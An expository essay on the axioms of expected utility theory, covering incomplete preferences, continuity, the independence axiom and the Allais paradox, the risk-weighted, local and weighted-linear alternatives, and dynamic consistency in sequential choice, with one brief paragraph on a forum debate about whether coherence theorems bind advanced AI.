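The central question is whether options that are no longer available may guide the traveller's choice. Gustafsson is right that a past option gives her no reason to act against what she now prefers. But she does not act against any preference when she refuses A and takes B, whereas the job candidate who resolves to decline all three offers must eventually choose a contract she likes less than the alternative. The traveller uses her past choices only to decide between options that her preferences leave open, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

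Gustafsson also relies on the principle that if a person's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. He asks how a requirement on the whole series could guide her if she broke no requirement at any moment. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz offered a counterexample in which a person is undecided between two complete rankings, one with Boston above both versions of the Austin trip and the other with Boston below both. The first ranking favours the swap to Boston and the second favours the swap back, but neither favours making both swaps. Gustafsson objects that this indecision does not steer her away from completing the series. The policy would, although following it requires her to consider her earlier choices.

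Contributors to an online forum have debated a similar question about advanced AI. Some claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that a capable AI will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. Critics replied that there are no such theorems, since results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's assume the axioms and don't show that violating them leads to losses. One commenter proposed exploiting an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but cannot compare A with C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. But if it knows about the later offers and plans ahead, it can choose A at the start.

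### Several utility functions

Incomplete preferences interfere with measuring an outcome's utility by finding a lottery that exactly matches it. Robert Aumann (1962) imagined a person who prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when the chance of tea is low, and prefers the lottery when the chance of tea is high. Her preference need not switch at an exact probability. She might prefer cocoa when the chance of tea is below 0.5, prefer the lottery when it is above 0.7, and be unable to decide in between. If coffee has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, then any number from 0.5 to 0.7 is an acceptable utility for cocoa.

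Aumann proved that, even without completeness, suitable versions of the other axioms guarantee a utility function u that gives a higher expected utility to L than to M whenever the person prefers L. But u also ranks lotteries that she cannot compare, so we cannot recover her preferences from it. To do that we need a set of utility functions, here called 𝒰. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that, with a suitable continuity condition,

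L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in 𝒰.

When her utility functions disagree about which of two options is better, she has no preference between them. Without completeness, the advice to maximise expected utility therefore becomes advice to avoid an option if another has at least as much expected utility on every function and more on some. This often leaves her several options to choose from.

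### Marbles and matchsticks

Lederman's puzzle is a more serious problem for incomplete preferences than the trades, because it doesn't involve a series of choices. Mira always wants more marbles and more matchsticks. She can't decide whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, and she still can't if the offer rises to five. Nor can she decide whether to trade two matchsticks for four marbles. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk.

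Now somebody offers her a coin toss. On heads she gets four matchsticks and gives up two marbles, and on tails she gets four marbles and gives up two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which seems a good reason to play. But she prefers neither possible result to what she already has. Under a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, a person should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. By that principle, she should not prefer to play.

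At first it is tempting to blame the averaging, since it ignores the fact that she gains one kind of object only when she loses the other. But independence leads to the same recommendation, using averages only for gambles in which a single kind of object is at stake:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good for Mira as no change, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.

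2. By independence, a game in which a coin decides which of these gambles she plays is also as good as no change. It has four equally likely results: she gains four matchsticks, loses four matchsticks, gains four marbles or loses four marbles.

3. Improve two of the results. If she would lose four matchsticks, give her four marbles as well, and if she would lose four marbles, give her four matchsticks as well. The game is now better than no change.

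4. In half the cases she now gains four matchsticks and has an even chance of losing four marbles or none. That is as good as getting four matchsticks for two marbles. In the other half she gains four marbles and has an even chance of losing four matchsticks or none, which is as good as getting four marbles for two matchsticks. By independence, the improved game is as good as Lederman's coin toss, so she should prefer the coin toss to no change.

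Mira must therefore violate either independence or Negative Dominance. If we represent her by a set of utility functions, she violates Negative Dominance. Suppose the set has two functions, one in which a marble counts three times as much as a matchstick and one in which the reverse is true.

| Change from what she has | Marble counts 3, matchstick 1 | Marble counts 1, matchstick 3 |
|---|---|---|
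| 4 matchsticks for 2 marbles | −2 | 10 |
| 4 marbles for 2 matchsticks | 10 | −2 |
| Even chance of either | 4 | 4 |

Each trade raises expected utility on some of the functions and lowers it on others, but playing raises it on all of them. Lederman finds it bizarre that someone with no preference for or against either trade should be eager for a coin to pick one, when she has no liking for coin tosses. A defender of independence can reply that every way of weighing marbles against matchsticks gives her a reason to play, though not always the same reason. Lederman instead develops a theory that gives up independence for people like Mira. Keeping independence and giving it up both have drawbacks that a person with complete preferences avoids, but only by having a rate of exchange between marbles and matchsticks, which Mira lacks.

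A similar conflict arises in judgements about what is better for a group. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, prove that if some values are incomparable, then under plausible background assumptions a weak form of Negative Dominance conflicts with a weak form of the Pareto condition that Harsanyi used. They take this as a general argument against incomparable values. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a complete social ranking, so anyone extending his approach to incomparable values has to deal with this conflict.

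### Ten dollars and a small risk of death

Continuity requires that if someone prefers ten dollars to no change, and no change to death, then she is indifferent between no change and some gamble that yields either ten dollars or death. A shopper who drives across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50 slightly raises her risk of dying in a crash, and few people think her irrational, even though many people's first reaction is that they would never risk their lives for ten dollars.

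Continuity also allows her to think death enormously bad. Suppose the highest risk of death she would accept for ten dollars is one in a million. If we set the utility of death at 0 and of ten dollars at 1, no change has a utility of 0.999999. The drop from no change to death is then 999,999 times as great as the gain from ten dollars, and the axiom excludes only an infinite ratio.

Some people may still insist that no amount of money is worth any risk of death. Gustafsson has an argument against them, which he concedes is only almost a money pump. Someone with these preferences would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of one in a million, and the same sum to remove a risk of one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore charge her that sum for reducing her risk by as little as he likes. But he gives her something she wants, so she never suffers a sure loss. Gustafsson grants that a person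 can violate continuity, obey the other axioms and be safe from sure losses. He finds the argument compelling for people who do not think one outcome infinitely worse than another, but someone who rejects continuity may think that some outcomes are infinitely worse than others.

A better objection comes from her everyday choices. Almost any two things she could do differ slightly in their risk of death. If safety always came first, she would almost never be able to choose a film, a meal or a walk because she enjoyed it. She could ignore very small risks, but then she would no longer be giving safety absolute priority.

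In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that much of the theorem holds without continuity. Each lottery gets a list of expected utilities instead of a single number, and the person compares the lists as a dictionary orders words. She compares EU₁ first, and EU₂ only if two lotteries have the same EU₁. This approach, called lexicographic or lexical utility, satisfies independence for the same reason that ordinary expected utility does.

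### Lexical utility and precaution

Under the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Critics have argued that no coherent decision rule can express the principle. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines an answer by Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches (2021). They set u₁ at −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and use u₂ for ordinary costs and benefits. The expected value of u₁ is then minus the probability of catastrophe, so the rule is to choose the option with the lowest risk of catastrophe, and to consider ordinary costs and benefits only if those risks are equal.

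Bartha and DesRoches defend the model partly on practical grounds. When people face a possible catastrophe and have only vague probabilities, calculating expected utility precisely may be futile, and a simple rule may give better results. Stefánsson accepts that this may often be true, but he objects to what the rule implies about value.

Suppose a government counts it as a catastrophe if x patients need intensive care during an epidemic. Its experts agree that at most x − 1 will need it without a lockdown, and the government decides that the economic benefit of staying open is worth that risk. Then one expert, whom everyone distrusts, predicts x patients. If the government gives his prediction any weight, no economic benefit can justify staying open. One more patient should not make so much difference, even if the hospitals can treat only x − 1.

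The government could make the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable result into a catastrophe. But for each policy there may then be a slightly riskier one, with one more patient and enough extra wealth to make it preferable. After enough steps the number of patients is clearly catastrophic, and the government must prefer the first policy to the last, however much wealth the last one brings. Its preferences then form a cycle, like the self-torturer's. If the government instead says that it may choose neither of two policies near the threshold, it can be left with no permissible option. Stefánsson concludes that the lexical rule must exaggerate tiny differences, permit cycles or lead to paralysis.

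Human extinction may have no such threshold, because almost going extinct is plausibly different in kind from going extinct, but the same problem arises for its probability. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, but nobody could be certain that the critics were wrong. Under the lexical rule, even the slightest doubt would have been enough to stop the experiment, however valuable it was. The physicists could have ignored risks below some minimum. But if that minimum were sharp, one more expert's dissent could raise the estimated risk just above it and so rule out the experiment, and if it were vague, the cycles and paralysis would return.

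## Independence and the Allais choices

A person can satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity and still rank lotteries in a way that no expected utility function can represent. Suppose somebody values A, B and C at 0, 50 and 100, as Simon does, but scores each lottery by the average of these values minus a hundredth of their variance. Every lottery gets one score, so his ranking is complete and transitive, and the scores change smoothly with the probabilities, so it is also continuous. A gamble that gives C with probability p, and otherwise A, scores 100p², so he is indifferent between B and a gamble with about a 71 per cent chance of C. Now suppose he must choose between two coin tosses. Both give him A on tails, but on heads one gives him B and the other gives him the 71 per cent gamble. The first toss scores 18.75 and the second 12.5, so he prefers the first, even though he is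 indifferent between B and the gamble.

Of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, only independence rules out the Allais preferences. Under this axiom, moving one percentage point of probability from one prize to another makes a lottery better or worse by the same amount, whatever else the lottery contains. This allows a lottery's value to be the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes, so most critics of the theorem have attacked this axiom. Fishburn and Wakker point out that the practical methods of decision analysis also depend on it.

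### How Samuelson changed his mind

In April and May 1950 Paul Samuelson wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but by 1952 he firmly supported expected utility. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, uses Samuelson's correspondence with Savage, Marschak and Friedman to reconstruct how his view changed.

Samuelson had thought of expected utility as a convenient simplification, like the assumption that each good contributes separately to a consumer's satisfaction. That assumption is often false, since a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the matching right one. Friedman and Savage tried to persuade him with a paper on why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), he replied that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

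According to the same account, a principle in one of Savage's letters converted Samuelson. If the result of one act is never better than that of another, and is worse in some possible event, "any sane preferer" would choose the other act. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first persuaded him with an argument about bets, and that in the summer of 1950 Samuelson found a reason he liked better after "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already remarked that two prizes in a lottery cannot both occur, so neither can complement the other.

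The HET Website illustrates the idea with two travel agencies. A customer prefers a ticket to Paris to a ticket to London. One agency offers her a chance of the Paris ticket, and the other offers an equal chance of the London ticket. Either agency might instead give her vouchers for London theatres. The vouchers would be worth more to her with a London ticket, but she can never have both, so they are no reason to go to the second agency.

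How much these arguments prove depends on what counts as a result. If results are final prizes, Savage's principle is dominance, which most critics of expected utility accept. To derive independence from it, we have to count lotteries as results too. Suppose one coin toss gives lottery L on heads, another gives lottery M on heads, and both give N on tails. If M is better than L, the principle favours the toss with M, provided that a lottery won on heads is worth what it would be worth alone. Samuelson's argument has a similar gap. As the HET Website puts it, the axiom rules out complementarity between lotteries rather than between outcomes. Someone can agree that an unwon prize never makes another prize more enjoyable, yet believe, as the man who subtracts variance does, that N affects how much L's risk matters to the whole gamble.

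### The sure-thing principle

Savage turned the idea into an axiom stated without probabilities. He imagined a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would. The businessman should therefore buy it even if he does not know who will win.

Under Savage's formal axiom, the sure-thing principle, a result that two acts share in some states of the world can't affect which act is better. Suppose bets A and B on a three-horse race both pay $3 if the first horse wins. If the second horse wins, A pays nothing and B pays $1. If the third wins, A pays $7 and B pays $5. A gambler who prefers A must still prefer it if both bets pay $4 instead of $3 when the first horse wins.

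This looks like independence in other words, but on its own it is weaker. Fishburn and Wakker explain that if there are at least three states that matter, then the sure-thing principle, together with a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, guarantees only that the person ranks acts by a sum of the form

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is what she gets in state i. Each state can have its own function, and the functions need not be one utility function multiplied by different probabilities.

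Known probabilities close the gap. Suppose the n states are equally likely and that she cares only about the probability of each prize, as the reduction assumption requires. Swapping the prizes in states 1 and 2 then makes no difference to her, so for any prizes x and y,

V₁(x) + V₂(y) = V₁(y) + V₂(x).

V₁(x) − V₂(x) is therefore the same for every prize x. The same is true of any other pair of states, so the functions differ only by constants. If we write their common part as u/n, the sum is the average of u, up to a constant. Continuity extends the result to probabilities that equal shares cannot express exactly. So for lotteries, the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent, but only if we assume reduction.

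### Allais's lotteries

Maurice Allais attacked the axiom at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and published his examples the following year. The best known asks for two choices. The first is between

- S₁: 1 million for certain
- R₁: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

The second is between

- S₂: an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing
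- R₂: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose S₁ and R₂. In the first choice, they do not want to risk getting nothing when they could be sure of a fortune. In the second, they will probably get nothing anyway, and the much larger prize seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning.

No vNM utilities fit this pair of preferences. If a person prefers S₁ to R₁, then

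u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) + 0.89·u(1m) + 0.01·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0).

If she prefers R₂ to S₂, then

0.10·u(5m) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m) + 0.89·u(0),

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) gives

0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m),

which contradicts the line above it. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of u, so neither the diminishing value of money nor any amount of Simon's caution can explain the choices.

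Savage presented the four lotteries as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| R₁ | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| S₂ | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| R₂ | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

If one of the last 89 tickets comes up, the choice makes no difference in either pair. In the other two columns, S₁ matches S₂ and R₁ matches R₂. So by the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers S₁ to R₁ must also prefer S₂ to R₂.

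In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage considered Allais's lotteries with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000, and admitted that he at first preferred the equivalents of S₁ and R₂. After arranging the tickets, he saw that both choices depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to S₂ and said that he had corrected an error.

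The table adds something that Allais's question leaves out, because it has one ticket decide the result of both lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker note that redrawing the problem in this way is justified only if the person cares about nothing except the probabilities. Fishburn's formula for people with cyclic preferences, in which φ(x, y) measures how strongly a person prefers x to y, shows how somebody might care about more. Let φ be 11 for a million over nothing, 1 for 5 million over 1 million, and 13 for 5 million over nothing. With shared tickets, the balance in favour of the safer option is 0.01 × 11 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.01 in both pairs, so she chooses S₁ and S₂. But if the lotteries in the second pair have separate draws, she might miss 5 million while winning nothing, and the balance becomes

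0.099 × 11 − 0.089 × 13 − 0.011 × 1 ≈ −0.08.

She now prefers R₂, and so makes Allais's choices without violating the sure-thing principle. But she violates reduction, because her ranking of two lotteries depends on how their tickets match up. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) therefore suggests that Allais and Savage's debate about independence might be better framed as a debate about transitivity and reduction.

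### What people choose, and whether they stand by it

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used more modest prizes in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people in Israel to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The choices were hypothetical, and a family's typical monthly income was then about 3,000 pounds. The sure sum was chosen by 82 per cent. They were also asked to choose between a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, and 83 per cent chose the latter. At least 61 per cent of the respondents gave both majority answers, and no assignment of utilities to the prizes allows both to maximise expected utility.

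Another of Kahneman and Tversky's examples scales the probabilities down instead of changing a common prize. Of 95 people, 80 per cent preferred 3,000 pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. With u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 times u(4,000), and the second requires it to be less.

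In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and it can reverse when researchers arrange the probabilities differently.

Whether people regard the choices as mistakes matters more to the question of rationality. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Paul Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave students written arguments for and against the axiom and let them choose again. Many still violated it after reading a clear argument for it. The paper ends with an imaginary conversation between Allais and Savage in which neither can show that the other is wrong.

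Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a result more favourable to Savage. They first asked people which of six rules, including independence and transitivity, they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with money depending on the answers. The same people then chose between lotteries and were shown any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had picked. Many changed their choices to fit the rules. In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60 per cent of participants picked all six rules, while about 65 per cent picked none of the control rules that the experiment also offered, so people were not simply agreeing to everything they were shown. Those who scored higher on a test of understanding tended to pick independence more often and its control rule less often.

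*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) modified the experiment to address the criticism that it neglected people who did not endorse an axiom. Support for the axioms then ranged from about 40 to more than 80 per cent. People violated an axiom in a clearly interpretable way in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 70 per cent of those violations were intentional.

Presentation probably accounts for some of the disagreement. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) let people reconsider choices that conflicted with expected utility, after breaking the axioms down into steps small enough to be self-evident. This is a reasonable way to expose a mistake, but someone can accept each step and still object to combining them, because she doubts that a lottery within a lottery is worth what it would be worth alone. If she changes her mind, it may be because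 the explanation hid what she objected to. The number of people who deliberately keep Allais's choices cannot settle whether rationality requires independence, but it makes it hard to call independence self-evident.

### Allais's rational man

Since the late 1970s researchers have mostly used the Allais choices as evidence that expected utility describes people badly. In *The Allais Paradox*, Philippe Mongin (2019) draws on the Paris conference and Allais's scattered writings to argue that Allais was making a normative argument about "the rational man" rather than the "real man". Savage's reply that he had corrected an error of his own therefore addressed the normative question Allais was raising.

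Allais kept attitudes to risk separate from the utility of wealth, so he could hold that a rational person may care about the spread of outcomes' values as well as their average. He thought that, near certainty, a prudent person has good reason to accept a lower average in return for security. If she is already likely to get nothing, she has little security to protect and may sensibly go for the larger prize. On this view, the last 89 tickets matter in the first choice because they make a prize certain under S₁.

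Mongin adds that Allais cared less about whether particular choices are rational than about whether the person making them is. Experiments could therefore provide evidence about what rationality permits. Researchers would need to find people who are rational by other standards, such as having coherent aims and using suitable means to reach them, and then observe their choices. A few studies in the 1970s took this approach and asked participants for their reasons, and Mongin recommends reviving it. A follower of Savage can answer that sensible people, including Savage himself, make errors. To show that a choice is not an error, its defender needs a general rule that permits it without also permitting absurd choices.

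### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers such a rule in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks that a rational person evaluating a gamble must consider the utilities and probabilities of its outcomes and also decide how much weight to give the better and worse ones. A function r represents this decision. It turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

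To value a lottery, put its outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The person starts with the worst outcome, which she is sure to equal or beat, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(q), where q is her chance of getting it. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², she is cautious, because an improvement she has an even chance of getting counts for only a quarter of its size.

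Suppose that nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that r(q) = q².

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 1 | 1 |
| R₁ | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| S₂ | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| R₂ | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

She chooses S₁ and R₂, as Allais expected. In both pairs, the riskier lottery gives her an extra 0.01 for a 10 per cent chance of getting 5 million instead of 1 million. But she loses 0.0199 in the first pair, where her chance of winning something falls from 100 to 99 per cent, and only 0.0021 in the second, where it falls from 11 to 10 per cent.

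Simon's curved f cannot accommodate the Allais choices, because it only changes the number attached to each outcome before the averaging. Shifting a percentage point of probability from one given outcome to another still always changes the average by the same amount. Buchak's r changes how the chances combine and leaves the utilities unchanged. If we give Simon an r instead of an f, his utilities can be the 0, 50 and 100 that he recognises, and his indifference between B and a ¾ chance of C requires only that r(¾) = ½.

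The two accounts agree about that choice but disagree about others. Let r be the power of q that passes through this point, about q^2.41. Suppose Simon chooses between two arrangements that both give him C if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the first gives him B and the second gives him the gamble with a ¾ chance of C. With a curved f he is indifferent between them, as independence requires. With the curved r, the first is worth about 59 to him and the second about 72, so he prefers the second. We could therefore tell from this choice which kind of caution he has.

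Whether r can account for Kahneman and Tversky's other example depends on its exact shape. With r(q) = q², dividing both chances by four divides both weights by 16, so it cannot reverse a preference between 3,000 and 4,000 pounds. But the preference does reverse if r(q) is the average of q and q² and utility is proportional to money. An 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is then worth 2,880, less than a sure 3,000, while a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 480, more than the 469 or so that a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 is worth. Prospect theory uses weights that look similar, but Buchak's cautious person need not misjudge any probability. She knows that her chance is 99 per cent, and r expresses how much a gain in 99 per cent of cases matters to her.

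Buchak keeps dominance, because swapping a prize for a better one never lowers the chance of doing at least as well as any given outcome. She also keeps the sure-thing principle for acts that rank the states in the same order. This weaker principle does not apply to Allais's lotteries, because R₁ pays less on ticket 1 than on the last 89 tickets, while S₂ pays more.

A follower of Savage will insist that the last 89 tickets are irrelevant, since the chooser gets the same from them whichever option she takes. Buchak can agree that if one of those tickets is drawn, it gives the chooser no reason to prefer either option. But before the draw, the tickets help determine the worst outcome each option can bring, and she may care about that. The two sides disagree about whether a gamble can be worth more or less than the sum of what its parts contribute, the question Samuelson's argument left open.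 Defenders of expected utility can try to settle the disagreement by asking whether the chooser would carry out her own plans (dynamic consistency), or by counting regret at losing a sure million as part of the outcome.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg (2017) make a different objection in *Risk Writ Large*. Winning a million doesn't settle how a life will go, and Buchak's formula is sensitive to all the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that, whatever happens in the lottery, unrelated luck has an even chance of adding 10 units of utility to the woman's life. This adds 5 to the expected utility of every option, so it doesn't change the choices of someone who maximises expected utility. But on Buchak's formula with r(q) = q², R₁ is now worth more than S₁ (about 3.54 against 3.5), and R₂ is worth more than S₂ (about 2.61 against 2.56).

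She now takes the riskier lottery both times, so she no longer shows Allais's pattern. When the unrelated luck is bad, winning 5 million instead of 1 million improves the middle of her range of possible lives, where r gives an improvement much more weight than near the top. Everyone's life contains risks of this kind, so the theory may not support the choices that made it attractive. Buchak could evaluate the lottery in isolation, but then she would have to explain why a person who cares about the overall shape of her prospects should ignore most of them.

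### Machina's local utilities

Economists had a practical reason to keep independence, since much of their work on insurance and investment seemed to rely on it. Mark Machina (1982) showed in *"Expected Utility" Analysis without the Independence Axiom* that much of that work still holds without the axiom if preferences change smoothly as probabilities change. Just as a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, a smooth ranking of lotteries is close to expected utility for small changes around any one lottery. The "local utility function" that describes these small changes can differ from one lottery to another.

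Suppose that a person assigns scores of 0, 5 and 6 to winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million. She values a lottery at its probability-weighted average score plus 5q², where q is her chance of winning anything. She then values S₁ at 10, R₁ at about 9.95, S₂ at about 0.61 and R₂ at 0.65, so she makes Allais's choices. A small increase in q raises 5q² by about 10q times that increase. Near a lottery with a chance q of winning, she therefore behaves as if the utilities of the three outcomes were 0, 5 + 10q and 6 + 10q.

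| Starting point | Local utilities | Points of chance of 5 million, in place of 1 million, that make up for one more point of chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0, 15, 16 | 15 |
| S₂ | 0, 6.1, 7.1 | 6.1 |

Both of Allais's riskier lotteries offer her ten percentage points more chance of the largest prize in exchange for one point more chance of nothing. She rejects this trade when she is sure of a million but accepts it when she will probably get nothing. If she had a single utility function, she would require the same rate of exchange in both cases. Machina proposed the general hypothesis that local utility functions become more risk-averse as the starting lottery gets better, and he showed that this accounts for the Allais choices and several similar findings. He also proved that if every local utility function flattens as money increases, the person avoids risk in general, much as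 in expected utility theory.

A defender of expected utility can accept all this as a description of behaviour. Smoothness is a mathematical convenience, and a smooth ranking can express almost any attitude, including a wish for more risk whenever things are going well. Machina's theory therefore gives no reason to think the person who adds 5q² is rational. But it does remove one argument against her, that nobody could reason systematically about risk without independence.

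### Weighted-linear utility

Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson (2024), in *Rational Risk-Aversion*, seek a position between expected utility theory and Buchak's. They agree with Buchak that expected utility forbids reasonable preferences, but object that her theory violates betweenness, the condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern stated explicitly. Betweenness implies that if two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is as good as either.

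A person with r(q) = q² breaks this condition. She is indifferent between a sure outcome with a utility of 1 and an even chance of 4 or 0, since ½² × 4 = 1. A coin toss between these two options gives her 4 with a probability of ¼, 1 with a probability of ½ and 0 with a probability of ¼. The toss is worth only 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75 to her, so she would give up something to avoid it, even though she is indifferent between the two options.

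Bottomley and Williamson also think that attitudes to risk should be able to vary with the stakes. If r(q) = q² and utility is proportional to money, a person refuses any 50–50 bet unless she can win more than three times what she might lose. On these assumptions, Samuelson's colleague, who would not risk $100 to win $200, would also refuse to risk one cent to win two.

They defend a formula that economists had studied since Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed it in 1979. Each outcome has a weight w(x), which is positive, as well as a utility, and the value of a lottery is

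V = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

If all the weights are equal, V is expected utility. If bad outcomes have larger weights, they count for more than their probabilities alone would allow. Because the outcomes of a small bet are nearly alike, their weights are nearly equal, and the person comes close to maximising expected utility.

For Allais's lotteries, let the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million be 0, 10 and 12, and their weights 3, 1 and 1. S₁ is worth 10. R₁ is worth

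(0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10) / (0.10 + 0.89 + 0.03) = 10.1/1.02 ≈ 9.90.

S₂ is worth 1.1/2.78, or about 0.40, and R₂ is worth 1.2/2.80, or about 0.43. The person prefers S₁ and R₂. With equal weights she would choose the riskier lottery both times, since R₁ has an expected utility of 10.1.

The formula satisfies betweenness because V is a balancing point. Rearranging it gives

p₁w(x₁)[u(x₁) − V] + … + pₙw(xₙ)[u(xₙ) − V] = 0.

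If two lotteries have the same V, this sum is zero for each, so it is also zero for any mixture of the two, which therefore has the same V. But if each is mixed with the same third lottery, one mixture can rank above the other, because the two lotteries' total weights may differ. Fishburn and Wakker describe theories of this type as keeping independence only among equally good lotteries.

An orthodox critic can object that the utility of leaving with nothing already reflects how bad that would be, so giving it three times the weight seems to count the same misfortune twice. Bottomley and Williamson can reply that u measures how good an outcome is, while w measures how much its possibility matters to someone facing a risk. Simon makes a similar distinction when he says that B is worth 50 but that he would still rather not gamble for C.

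It is hard to defend betweenness without also defending full independence. The natural reason to accept betweenness is that a coin toss between equally good options will give the person one of them, and it doesn't matter which. But suppose that L and M are equally good, and she must choose between two coin tosses. One gives her L on heads, the other gives her M on heads, and both give her N on tails. On heads it doesn't matter whether she gets L or M, and on tails she gets N either way, so the two tosses seem equally good. Anyone convinced by the first argument should find this one tempting, but it is an argument for full independence. To accept only the first, she must hold that the possibility of getting N can make one of L and M better than the other, for instance because a risk she would happily take on its own is unwelcome when it threatens an otherwise good prospect.

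## Whether violating independence defeats itself over a series of choices

The woman who makes Allais's choices by Buchak's formula has so far chosen only once, before anyone draws a ticket. Suppose the draw now has two stages. First, she learns whether her ticket is one of the 89 that pay 1 million whichever option she chooses. If it is, she collects the million. If it is one of the other 11, she chooses between 1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 5 million with a 1/11 chance of nothing.

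Decision theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree. At a chance node, a random event with known probabilities determines which branch the person follows, and at a decision node she chooses the branch herself. Every path ends in a prize. The woman can make two plans. If she plans to take the million at the decision node, she is sure of a million, which is Allais's S₁. If she plans to gamble there, her overall chance of 5 million is 0.11 × 10/11, or 10 per cent, and the plan amounts to R₁.

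With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes and r(q) = q², the first plan is worth 1 and the second 0.9901, so at the start she plans to take the million. But if she reaches the decision node, only eleven tickets remain. The million is still worth 1, while the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers to gamble. Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning the plan she prefers at the start includes a choice she will not want to make if she reaches the node.

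This cannot happen to someone who maximises expected utility. She values a plan at 0.89·u(1m) plus 0.11 times the expected utility of the option it includes at the decision node, so the better plan always includes the better option at that node.

Allais's second pair gives the same tree, except that the 89 tickets pay nothing instead of a million. In this tree the woman plans to gamble, and she still wants to when she reaches the decision node. A different r would not remove the problem, because anyone with Allais's preferences plans differently for the two trees even though the choice at the decision node is the same in both. If she considers that choice afresh when she reaches it, she must abandon her plan in one of the trees.

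### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose the woman can pay, before the first announcement, to have the gamble removed from the tree. The fee lowers her utility by 0.005 whatever happens. Whether she pays depends on how she thinks about her later choice.

A naive chooser picks the best plan and assumes she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, predicting what she will want at each later node and counting only the results she can expect. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and then sticks to it, even where she would choose differently if she considered the later node afresh.

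| Chooser | Pays the fee? | At the decision node | Overall result | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Gambles | R₁ | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Has no choice left | 1 million, less the fee | 0.995 |
| Resolute | No | Takes the million | 1 million | 1 |

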